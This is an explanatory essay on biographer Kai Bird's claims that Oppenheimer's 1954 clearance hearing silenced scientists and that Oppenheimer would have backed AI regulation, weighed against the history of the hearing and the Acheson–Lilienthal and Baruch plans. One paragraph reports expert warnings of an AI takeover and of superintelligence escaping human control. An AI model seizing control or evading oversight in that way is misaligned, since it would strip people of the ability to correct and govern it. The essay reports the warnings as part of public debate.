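# Kai Bird on what Oppenheimer's story teaches about governing AI

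## Kai Bird, the 2023 film and what he said about AI

Kai Bird, born in 1951, is an American historian and journalist. He and Martin J. Sherwin wrote *American Prometheus* (2005), a biography of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The book won the Pulitzer Prize for biography in 2006, and Christopher Nolan drew on it for his film *Oppenheimer*. The film opened on 21 July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

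Bird used the attention to draw lessons for artificial intelligence, and they hardly changed over the following year. In 1954 the American government publicly humiliated its most famous scientist for speaking his mind on policy. Bird argued that other scientists took this as a warning, and that the country therefore faced AI with too few experts willing to explain the choices in public. He also said Oppenheimer would have wanted AI regulated, as he had wanted nuclear weapons controlled. Bird usually made these points in a sentence or two within a longer conversation about the bomb, so his exact words, their date and the question he was answering all matter.

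### The biographer and his subject

Sherwin, a historian of nuclear weapons, signed the contract for the book in 1980 and, by Bird's estimate, did 95 percent of the research. That research came to some 50,000 pages of documents and more than 200 interviews, according to Van Leuven in *Prometheus Unbound*. Sherwin had not started writing when Bird joined him in 2000, and the two needed another five years to finish. Sherwin died on 6 October 2021, two days before the studio announced Nolan's film and a year before ChatGPT, so the lessons about AI are Bird's alone. Bird has also written about the lawyer John J. McCloy, the brothers McGeorge and William Bundy, and the CIA officer Robert Ames, all of whom made or served American foreign policy. His degrees are in history and journalism, and he talks about AI as someone who has spent his career studying governments and their advisers.

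Three scripts by other writers failed before Nolan's. Bird and Sherwin responded to one of them with a memo listing 108 historical falsehoods. Bird liked Nolan's version. He said in Pioneer Institute's *Pulitzer Winner Kai Bird on Robert Oppenheimer & the Atomic Bomb* (2024), an education podcast episode, that he could recognise whole paragraphs of dialogue from the biography.

Oppenheimer was born in New York in 1904. He studied quantum physics in Germany and brought the new subject to Berkeley, where he moved to the political left in the 1930s. He gave money to causes that the Communist Party sponsored, though Bird and Sherwin concluded that he never joined it. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, knew about these ties but needed him anyway. In 1943 Oppenheimer became director of Los Alamos, the secret weapons laboratory in New Mexico. His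 team exploded a test bomb on 16 July 1945, and within a month American aircraft had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Oppenheimer was suddenly the best-known scientist in the country. In Penguin Random House's *A Conversation with Kai Bird & Martin Sherwin*, his biographers describe this triumph as mixed with tragedy, because his pride became a burden once he realised that others had misled him about the need to use the bomb.

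That autumn he told an audience in Philadelphia that atomic bombs were weapons of aggression and terror, and cheap enough for any country to build. He argued for international control by a body with authority over all states. He also advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons and nuclear energy from 1947 to 1975. After the first Soviet test in 1949, he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and is far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. He needed a security clearance, the government's permission to see secret information, for this advisory work, and the AEC took it away in 1954 after a closed hearing. Bird told David Remnick in WNYC Studios' *Adapting Oppenheimer's Life Story to Film, with Biographer Kai Bird* that this happened because the armed services wanted to spend more on these weapons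 and Oppenheimer, the father of the atomic bomb, was standing in the way.

### The "Oppenheimer moment"

The film came out during a public argument about AI. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid the groundwork for systems such as ChatGPT, told the *New York Times* that he had regrets about his life's work. The same month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports. Hollywood actors joined screenwriters on strike in the week of the film's New York preview, and *Hollywood 2023* (2023), a report of that evening, lists AI as a primary issue for both unions.

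At the preview, Nolan said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer Moment'", according to Weiss in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*. Nolan was relaying what others had said, and he named none of them in the remarks Weiss quotes. He understood the researchers to be asking what responsibilities scientists have when their inventions may have unintended consequences. When the moderator, NBC's Chuck Todd, asked whether Silicon Valley really understood the implications, Nolan answered, "They say that they do." He offered Oppenheimer's story as a cautionary tale without easy answers.

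Nolan compares the present moment in AI to 1945, when the makers of the atomic bomb saw what they had made. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later made the same comparison on a podcast. Platformer reports that he likened the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and spoke of scientists looking at their creation and asking what they had done. Bird's main lesson is about 1954 and how the government treated Oppenheimer after he spoke out. Someone could accept Nolan's comparison and reject Bird's lesson, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse because both invoke Oppenheimer.

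Some readers immediately rejected the whole comparison. Kim and Lesher, in *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, a newspaper op-ed of July 2023, argued that duty and patriotism drove the nuclear scientists, whereas greed drives AI. The dispute has continued in the years since the film. In July 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan*, was still presenting the "Oppenheimer moment" remark to technology readers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies have misdirected AI policy, while Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), published in December, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have real influence and a corresponding moral and political responsibility.

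### What Bird said, and when

Bird discussed AI in public before the film came out. He spoke at the Aspen Ideas Festival about an NBC documentary on Oppenheimer, alongside its director, Christopher Cassel, and the journalist Andrea Mitchell. Aspen Institute's *Aspen Ideas Festival Releases 2023 Agenda* (2023) gives the date as 24 June 2023. The hour-long session also touched on current topics including Ukraine, the pandemic and the development of AI, according to NBCUniversal's *Christopher Nolan Tells the Story of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023).

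The New York preview followed on 15 July, the day before the anniversary of the first bomb test. Bird sat on the panel with Nolan, the physicists Kip Thorne and Carlo Rovelli, and Thom Mason, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Nolan made the remarks on AI that made the news. In the remark Weiss quotes, which does not mention AI, Bird hoped that the film would start a conversation about the need "to have scientists as public intellectuals to advise us". By a public intellectual he means a scientist who explains policy choices in plain language and takes sides on them.

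Two days later, on 17 July, Bird raised AI himself in a *New York Times* op-ed, which the Oman Observer carried as *The tragedy of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). Most of it concerns Oppenheimer's fall, which Bird connects to Donald Trump's politics through Roy Cohn, chief counsel to the anti-communist senator Joseph McCarthy and later Trump's mentor. Bird writes that the "real tragedy" was the warning the case sent to all scientists. He gives AI one paragraph of two sentences. In the first, he says that AI will transform life and work, yet the country lacks the "informed civil discourse with its innovators" that could help it regulate wisely. In the second, he tells politicians which people they should listen to, including Altman. The op-ed ends with Oppenheimer's belief that nobody can halt the scientific quest or un-invent the bomb, but that people can learn to regulate such technologies.

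His fullest answer came on 20 July, in PBS's *Kai Bird on the Triumph and Tragedy of Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). When the interviewer, Walter Isaacson, asked whether he saw a connection to AI, Bird said, "Oh, absolutely." He complained that a society "drenched in science and technology" has few scientists who can explain the policy choices in plain English, and he traced part of the shortage to 1954. Later, when asked whether the bomb had prevented another world war, he described Oppenheimer's idea of an international authority that could inspect every laboratory and factory in the world. He then returned to AI unprompted, saying that if Oppenheimer were alive, "he would be making the same argument", that society must understand the consequences of AI and regulate it. That sentence is the only basis for calling Oppenheimer a supporter of AI regulation, and it is Bird's guess about a man who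 died in 1967.

AI was a smaller part of two other interviews that month. On the *New Yorker*'s radio programme, broadcast in the week of the film's release, the magazine's editor, Remnick, asked Bird whether any scientist today resembled Oppenheimer as a public intellectual and dissident. Bird replied that 1954 had taught several generations of scientists, abroad as well as in America, to keep to their "narrow lane". The WNYC Studios transcript mentions AI, alongside biomedical breakthroughs, as an example of a subject that the country leaves to "non-expert politicians". In Live Science's *Who was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, an interview from the days before the release, AI appears only in the last answer, about how people would remember Oppenheimer in a hundred years. Bird said that one would expect a society grappling with AI to turn to scientists and technologists, but that many people distrust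 them, and that "We need more Oppenheimers".

On the day the film opened, Bird endorsed Senator Ed Markey's bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, as The Week's *Biographer who inspired 'Oppenheimer' backs bill banning use of AI* reported. This is the only specific AI measure he is known to have backed, and it is at least as much about nuclear weapons as about AI. In the statement that Fox News printed, "too dangerous to gamble with" refers to nuclear weapons. Less than a month later he endorsed a bill for nuclear abolition, in a statement that NuclearBan.US (2023) released, so the Markey endorsement fits his wider advocacy on nuclear arms. Markey invoked Oppenheimer for a much broader set of measures in his Scientific American article, *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, where he asks Congress for children's privacy rules, transparency for algorithms and broad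 regulation of AI. Bird's statement supports none of these broader measures, though nothing he has said conflicts with them.

The comparison with AI kept appearing in coverage of Bird after the summer. According to the summary of a Physics World podcast interview, *The biographer who inspired Christopher Nolan's blockbuster film Oppenheimer*, Bird sees parallels between the dawn of the nuclear age and both AI and climate change. In March 2024, days before the Academy Awards, AFP interviewed him about the film, which had by then taken $1 billion. Prothom Alo published the interview as *'Luckiest' Oppenheimer biographer rooting for Oscar wins* (2024). The article mentions AI in the reporter's paraphrase of Bird, a sentence about the lack of famous scientists willing to speak out on politics. Bird's quoted words are about Oppenheimer's humiliation and the warning it gave scientists not to leave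 their "narrow band of expertise". The paraphrase agrees with what he had said elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence than his own words.

Bird came closest to specifics on the Pioneer Institute podcast on 17 July 2024, where he brought up AI twice without being asked. Early on, he said that one reason Oppenheimer's life still matters is the need for scientists who can explain AI. Near the end, one of the hosts asked what lessons teachers and students should take from that life, and Bird cited Altman's talk of another "Oppenheimer moment". In his account of the phrase, Oppenheimer had wanted people to think hard about how to regulate atomic weapons, and AI scientists were now asking for a similar debate. Bird asked what rules there should be about privacy and against "fake narratives". He didn't answer either question and called the problem very difficult.

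That is his last known remark on AI. He and his wife, Susan Goldmark, went on to write *American Scoundrel* (2026), a biography of Roy Cohn. His conversations that year, such as WNYC's *Kai Bird on Roy Cohn, a Founding Father of Donald Trump's America* (2026) and PBS News' *Roy Cohn's continued influence on politics and Trump traced in 'American Scoundrel'* (2026), centre on Cohn and Trump. The 2023 op-ed had connected 1954 to both demagogic politics and the silence of scientists in the present, and Bird's later work as a historian pursued the political connection.

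### Three claims

Bird names artificial intelligence in eight sentences across the op-ed and the four interviews from 2023 and 2024 that record his own words. In those sentences and the passages around them, he makes three separate claims.

Bird's historical claim is that the punishment of Oppenheimer silenced other scientists, which helps explain why so few of them guide the public on AI. He qualified it, telling Remnick that the hearing was "partly" the cause and AFP that it was "part of the reason".

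Bird also takes from Oppenheimer the idea that a dangerous technology can be regulated but not stopped. He applies only the point about regulation to AI, saying explicitly that society should regulate it. When he says that nobody can stop the science, he is talking about physics and the bomb.

The remaining claim is Bird's own advice that politicians should listen to experts. In the *Times* op-ed, those experts include "technology innovators," which would give the people who build AI a say in how the government regulates it.

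## The 1954 hearing and the silence of scientists

Bird has never set out his argument about 1954 step by step, but its parts are easy to assemble from the 2023 interviews, the *Times* op-ed and a longer essay he published that July:

1. The government punished Oppenheimer for his views on nuclear policy, and not because he was a danger to its secrets.
2. Other scientists took this as a warning and, for generations, kept to what Bird calls their "narrow lane".
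3. Few respected scientists therefore take part in public debate about AI, and politicians without expertise settle the matter among themselves.

The evidence for the claim about Oppenheimer is strong, with one complication. The evidence for the claim about other scientists is mixed, and the claim about AI was already doubtful when Bird made it.

### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

By 1953 Oppenheimer had enemies across Washington. He had opposed the crash programme for the hydrogen bomb and annoyed the Air Force by recommending air defences and small battlefield weapons when it wanted bigger bombs and long-range bombers. Lewis Strauss, whom President Eisenhower made chairman of the AEC that June, also disliked him personally. Before Congress in 1949, Oppenheimer had mocked Strauss's worries about exporting radioactive isotopes. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history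 that quotes many of the documents, records that Strauss told Eisenhower he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. One AEC security official dismissed the letter as "a rehash of old stuff". Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance anyway on 3 December, when his staff feared that Senator McCarthy would soon turn on the president. On 21 December Strauss showed Oppenheimer a list of charges and gave him less than a day to decide what to do. Oppenheimer refused to resign, because that would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve. Most of the charges concerned his left-wing friends and donations before he went to Los Alamos, but the last concerned policy. The AEC alleged that he had kept opposing the hydrogen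 bomb after President Truman approved it and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

Einstein, Oppenheimer's colleague at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, thought he should walk away. Bird recounts their conversation in the op-ed that the Oman Observer carried, relying on Oppenheimer's secretary, who witnessed it. Einstein argued that Oppenheimer had no duty to submit to a witch-hunt, and that if this was America's reward for his service, he should turn his back on the country. Oppenheimer said he could not. Einstein then told his assistant, "There goes a narr", Yiddish for a fool. Oppenheimer's clearance was going to expire at the end of June anyway, so he could have walked away and kept his post at the Institute, his fame and his freedom to speak. Bird writes in the op-ed that Einstein was right, but that Oppenheimer was also right to fight the charges. He told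 Live Science that Oppenheimer fought because he wanted to stay inside the establishment and meet with the president.

The episode that hurt Oppenheimer most began in the winter of 1942–43. The AEC commissioner Henry DeWolf Smyth (1954) gives its chronology in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French and a close friend, sounded Oppenheimer out on behalf of George Eltenton, who wanted technical information for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer flatly refused, but did not report the approach for some months. In August 1943 he told an Army security officer about it, but withheld Chevalier's name and claimed there had been three approaches instead of one. He named Chevalier that December, when General Groves ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that he had made up the earlier story, and in 1954 he testified that he had done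 so to protect his friend. He had also kept in touch with Chevalier, and visited him in Paris in December 1953.

The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray. Strauss had picked the members. They spent the week beforehand studying Oppenheimer's files with Roger Robb, the trial attorney Strauss had hired for the AEC, and without the defence. The FBI listened in on Oppenheimer's lawyers, and its liaison officer carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of the year. Bird (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Nullified and Vindicated*, adds that the AEC blackmailed friendly witnesses and denied Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, the clearance he needed to read the evidence, though according to the correspondence Garrison at first chose not to apply. When he changed his mind in late March, the AEC told him there was no longer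 time, although Robb's clearance had taken eight days.

The best-remembered testimony came from Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the board that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Much later, Teller recalled that he had intended to support Oppenheimer until Robb showed him part of Oppenheimer's testimony just before he testified. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Edward Teller on “Loyalty” (1948)*, doubts that Teller changed the result. Teller was one of forty witnesses, and his testimony fills 18 of the transcript's 992 pages. Oppenheimer's fills 230, and in it he came across as inconsistent and admitted lying to security officers.

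The board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but two of its three members recommended against restoring his clearance. They held that the hydrogen bomb project would have gone ahead more vigorously with his enthusiastic support, and that this had affected the country's security. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, the third member, Ward Evans, replied that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb at all.

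On 29 June the AEC upheld the recommendation by four votes to one, but on different grounds. In the majority opinion, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) denied attaching any importance to Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb, to which it said he was "entitled". It relied on "fundamental defects" in his character, with the Chevalier lies first among six examples, and on his continuing association with communists. Smyth alone voted to restore the clearance. He called the Chevalier lies inexcusable, but he wrote that the security system was "nothing to worship". He thought the only proper question was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets, and years of surveillance had produced no sign that he ever had.

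### The 2022 order and Wellerstein's objection

Bird and Sherwin began trying to overturn the 1954 decision after winning their Pulitzer. Two energy secretaries under President Obama declined to act. The effort succeeded only after 43 senators had signed a letter and the director of Los Alamos and all eight of his living predecessors had supported it. On 16 December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules, which made the proceeding unfair. According to Smithsonian magazine's *U.S. Reverses 1954 Removal of J. Robert Oppenheimer’s Security Clearance*, she also wrote that the decision was based less on genuine security concerns than on the AEC's disagreement with Oppenheimer over nuclear weapons. But she left open whether he had deserved a clearance on the merits.

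Bird's essay treats the order as a vindication. Wellerstein (2022) argued in *Oppenheimer*, written within days of the order, that it fell short of that. He agrees with Bird that the case was a sham and that nobody seriously thought Oppenheimer was a danger to the country. But he believes the AEC would probably have revoked the clearance even if it had followed its own rules. Oppenheimer had lied repeatedly to security officers. While running Los Alamos, he also had an affair with Jean Tatlock, a former girlfriend with communist ties, and he told the board that this was consistent with good security. Wellerstein asks readers to imagine a weapons laboratory director today whose family and friends had ties to the Proud Boys, a far-right group. He doesn't think the AEC could have excused Oppenheimer without implying that it was acceptable to lie to security personnel.

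Smyth looked at the same facts and voted the other way, so no one can say more than "probably." The objection also weakens Bird's wider argument less than one might expect. A chilling effect occurs when many people stay silent because they saw one person punished for speaking, and it depends on what they think the punishment was for. Scientists in 1954 could read the board's complaint about Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm. Wellerstein's point matters more for how many scientists took the hearing as a warning, since those with no communist friends and no lies on file had less to fear.

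### Did other scientists keep quiet?

Testimony from the time supports Bird's claim that they did. Wellerstein reports that his friend Ed Friedman, then an undergraduate at MIT, tried to organise a protest for Oppenheimer in 1954, and his professors told him to keep his head down if he didn't want political trouble. On 12 June, between the board's finding and the AEC's vote, the council of the American Physical Society issued a statement predicting that advisers who feared later punishment would give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". The American Institute of Physics printed the statement in *Physics Today*. Lloyd Berkner, who oversaw the Brookhaven laboratory, worried that scientists would start avoiding any idea with a possible military use.

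But a public statement by the country's leading physicists suggests that scientists were not silent. Most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos, an AEC laboratory, also spoke up for Oppenheimer. The Federation of American Scientists (1954) reported that every permanent member of the Institute for Advanced Study had signed a declaration of confidence in him. When Strauss visited Los Alamos that July, the Federation's branch there gave him a six-point plan for reforming the clearance system, which included explicit protection for the right to dissent.

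Scientists went on protesting in the years that followed. In the last days of his life, Einstein signed a manifesto with the philosopher Bertrand Russell warning that nuclear war could end the human race. Russell released it in July 1955 with eleven signatories, most of them scientists. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear tests that more than 9,000 scientists had signed. Eisenhower, whose administration had shut Oppenheimer out of government work, responded to the Soviet Sputnik satellite by setting up the President's Science Advisory Committee in the White House. Oppenheimer was more cautious than many of the people who had watched his punishment. He still gave well-received public lectures, but he did not sign the manifesto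 or attend the first Pugwash conference.

The historian Lawrence Badash, in *Science in the McCarthy Period*, goes further and describes the era as a "training ground" for scientists as citizens. He finds little evidence that they carried out their threat to stop advising the government. His examples suggest that publicity often worked. When the State Department refused Pauling a passport in 1952, an outcry in Britain, France and America forced it to give way and create an appeal process. When Strauss tried to block a passport for Ralph Lapp, a physicist who wrote critically about nuclear testing, Lapp threatened to call a press conference and got the passport. Badash concedes that such victories were few and mostly minor. His cases also involve people who fought back, and scientists who chose to keep quiet left historians much less evidence.

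Rubinson's *Redefining Science* fits the evidence on both sides better. He calls the verdict an "ultimatum" about how scientists could advise the government. Scientists did not break with the government, though some had predicted they would. In the late 1950s a new group of advisers came forward who were eager for influence and prepared to keep their moral objections to nuclear weapons out of their advice. In his biography of Oppenheimer, reviewed in Distillations' *Social Scientist* (2009), the sociologist Charles Thorpe similarly argues that the hearing taught scientists that they were technical experts and nothing more. If that is right, Bird's "narrow lane" was real. It limited which arguments scientists used, but they made those arguments often and in public.

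The dates are also a problem for Bird. Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), which covers the period leading up to the Oppenheimer affair according to Physics World's *atomic secrets and the red scare*, shows that loyalty investigations stifled scientists' politics well before the hearing. Even Teller was uneasy, writing to the director of Los Alamos in 1948 that he did not want a job in which he would have to avoid a friend for being a communist. By 1954 the University of California had already fired many professors who refused to sign a loyalty pledge. The hearing was the most famous case in a years-long campaign, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign.

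The caution had also faded by the 1980s, when many of the technically minded scientists had joined a popular movement for disarmament and were making moral arguments again, according to Allison (2017), in a review of *Redefining Science*. Thirty years of caution is long enough to justify Bird's talk of generations, but it ended well before 2023. In addition, many of the computer scientists who matter in the AI debate trained outside the United States and never needed a security clearance.

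Bird compares Oppenheimer to Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the WNYC Studios interview, he said that, in a sense, the same thing had happened to both men. Fauci gave the public scientific advice and changed it when the facts changed, and politicians questioned his integrity. Politicians did respond to both men's advice by attacking their character. But Fauci stayed in his post until he retired at the end of 2022 and continued to explain himself on television throughout, so he is a poor example of a scientist who kept out of public debate.

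In the essay, Bird uses Fauci to make a different point, that Americans distrust scientists, and he blames this "in some discernible measure" on the 1954 hearing. Public distrust is different from fear among scientists, since people can distrust experts who speak out often. Bird offers no evidence that the hearing caused this distrust, and Americans had many newer disputes with scientists during the pandemic, from school closures to vaccine mandates.

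### AI scientists in public

When Bird complained in July 2023 that America was leaving AI to "non-expert politicians", prominent AI scientists had already been acting as public intellectuals in his sense for months, addressing both the public and Congress. Hinton had left Google in May, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, had signed an open letter in March that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton and Bengio both signed the extinction-risk statement in May, along with hundreds of other researchers and executives. Altman and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee that month, and Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell did so on 25 July, four days after the film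 opened. LeCun publicly dismissed the talk of extinction.

AI scientists have continued to warn about the technology in public. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Hinton warned at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. The best-known pressures on AI researchers have come from employers, not from a government board. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and the three safety researchers who lost their jobs at OpenAI in October 2026 were in dispute with the company.

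The weaker claim that scientists speak about AI but do not shape policy might still hold. Bird comes close to making it in the op-ed when he asks politicians to "listen more". The record since then is mixed. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio supported a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, that drew on the group's report. Bengio has also led an international scientific report on AI safety at the request of governments. But when he and Hinton joined a call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, the leading companies continued their work.

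Scientists have influenced some AI policy but lost on several of the measures that the most worried among them wanted. Oppenheimer was in much the same position before the hearing. In 1949 he had a security clearance, enormous fame and the chair of the AEC's main advisory committee, and nobody had silenced him. Truman heard his advice against the hydrogen bomb and went ahead anyway. More outspoken scientists would not necessarily have changed that decision.

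## International control and the case for regulating AI

Bird's second argument starts from a belief he attributes to Oppenheimer, that nobody can stop discovery but societies can learn to regulate its results. In an op-ed that the Oman Observer carried, Bird writes that Oppenheimer was trying to start a conversation about regulating nuclear weapons, that politicians "chose to silence him", and that the result was a costly and dangerous arms race. With another technological revolution coming, Bird wants the country to have that conversation in time.

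Bird asked for much less on AI than on the bomb. On PBS, he described a ban on nuclear weapons and a world inspectorate. When he applied Oppenheimer's argument to AI, he called only for understanding the consequences and regulating, without a ban, inspectors or an international body. "Regulate" could mean anything from a privacy law to a world monopoly on the most powerful computers, and Oppenheimer's proposal for atomic energy was much closer to the monopoly.

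### Discovery and manufacture

In a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director, Oppenheimer explained why scientists could not have held back from building the bomb. The laboratory has republished the speech as Oppenheimer's *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He listed motives people had given, including fear of a German bomb, curiosity and a sense of adventure, but said the real reason was "an organic necessity", because a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the power that follows.

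That claim is about what scientists value, and it does not show that governments cannot stop anyone from building anything. Oppenheimer did not think so either, because later in the same speech he proposed an agreement under which no country would make bombs. The record from those years supports a distinction between discovery and manufacture. Knowledge leaked despite efforts to keep it secret, while a bomb programme needed factories that a government could decline to pay for. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission results secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews research that found he had limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later got through the much tighter security of the Manhattan Project. But Britain, which had started its bomb programme first, paused it during the war because it needed the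 resources elsewhere.

In the speech, Oppenheimer also defended scientists who resisted any attempt to treat science as "a thing that must be watched and managed". The passage is awkward for Bird because, on its own, it would make Oppenheimer an opponent of AI regulation. In his proposals of the following year, he reconciled this view with his support for control by leaving most research free and controlling the dangerous materials and plants, since no one can build a bomb from physics papers without enriched uranium or plutonium.

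AI is harder to divide in this way. When a company trains a large model, it is both running an experiment to find out what its methods can do and manufacturing the product, a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. So Bird's premise applies only partly to AI. It gives a reason to doubt that anyone can suppress the ideas behind AI, but it is not an argument against banning the construction of particular systems, just as it was not an argument against banning bombs.

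### What Oppenheimer proposed

Oppenheimer met President Truman on 25 October 1945. In Bird's account on PBS, he meant to argue for international control, but Truman interrupted to ask when the Russians would get the bomb. Oppenheimer guessed a few years, but Truman said never. Oppenheimer realised that the president believed in an atomic secret that did not exist, and said in frustration that he had blood on his hands. Truman was offended, ended the meeting and told an aide that he never wanted to see the "crybaby scientist" again.

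Oppenheimer was right about the Russians, who tested a bomb less than four years later, but as lobbying the meeting was a disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose *International Control of Powerful Technology* studies the period for lessons about AI, give the meeting as one reason his role in 1946 policymaking was limited to helping draft a report. They conclude that technical experts can greatly influence such questions but need to be politically savvy.

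In the Los Alamos speech eight days later, he suggested four points for a first agreement. The countries would treat it as temporary and rewrite it within a year or two. A joint commission would develop peaceful atomic energy, with powers that heads of state could not review. The agreement would more or less force countries to exchange scientists and students, and nobody would make bombs. He called atomic energy a "pilot plant" for a new kind of international collaboration, partly because the field was so new that vested interests in most countries were still weak. AI in 2026 is a large industry with strong vested interests.

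The detailed plan came in March 1946. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson had appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority. Three of the others were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and he shaped most of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants worked almost continuously for seven weeks and described a system that none of them had in mind at the start.

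Work on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* began with the usual search for a way to make inspection work, but the report concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard. Its chapter on national rivalry, reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains why. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium. If countries may run reactors provided they keep the plutonium out of bombs, inspectors have to catch every diversion, and each country has a reason to cheat because it suspects its rivals of cheating.

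The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous activities away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the plants that could produce material for bombs. Any country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for. Inspectors could treat the mine itself as a "red light", without having to judge the country's intentions.

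They also thought that a body with only police powers would fail because able scientists would not join it, and it would soon know too little to recognise a new route to the bomb. So the authority would do its own research, including research on atomic explosives. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single power would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would share what it knew in stages and could go on making bombs for a time after the authority opened.

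Bird's summary on PBS keeps the worldwide reach of this plan but leaves out its central idea. He describes an authority that monitors and inspects, which the consultants considered first and judged too weak. Such an authority is closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and mostly inspects and advises. If Oppenheimer really were "making the same argument" about AI, he might want an international laboratory to take over the most dangerous work from companies and governments. Bird has not proposed this, though Hatz notes that some scholars have revived the idea for emerging technologies.

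### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. The version he put to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 kept the authority but returned mining and refining to private industry. It also called for swift and certain penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council would be able to veto. The consultants had left enforcement out on purpose, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Energy Department history on OSTI.

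Baruch's first step was a survey of Soviet resources, with nothing comparable from the American side. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium deposits and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Acheson thought the fight over the veto was pointless because, if a great power broke the agreement, the others would face a possible war and no voting rule would help them.

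Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. His plan required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and left each government to punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have given up its bombs with no reliable way of knowing whether anyone else was building them. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

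### Did silencing Oppenheimer cause the arms race?

Bird's causal claim gets the order of events wrong. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, and the Soviets first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, and American scientists tested one in November 1952. The hearing that silenced Oppenheimer did not open until April 1954. Most of the weapons were built after that, and Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of weapons at more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. But by 1954 both countries were committed to the race, and Oppenheimer had lost the arguments that might have prevented it years earlier.

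Oppenheimer was also no longer making those arguments in the form Bird describes. In the op-ed, Bird writes that Oppenheimer warned the generals that atomic bombs were weapons of terror and not for the battlefield. That fits his speeches of 1945, but by the early 1950s he was recommending small battlefield weapons himself. Nolan told Mecklin (2023) that he had come to fear this kind of talk most, even from Oppenheimer.

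Bird could answer that "silenced" is the wrong word, because officials overruled Oppenheimer long before they punished him, and that the damage came from ignoring his advice. This is a better argument, though "ignored" is not quite right either, since the United States did offer the world an altered version of his plan. The argument also depends on whether his advice would have worked, which cannot be determined from the dates.

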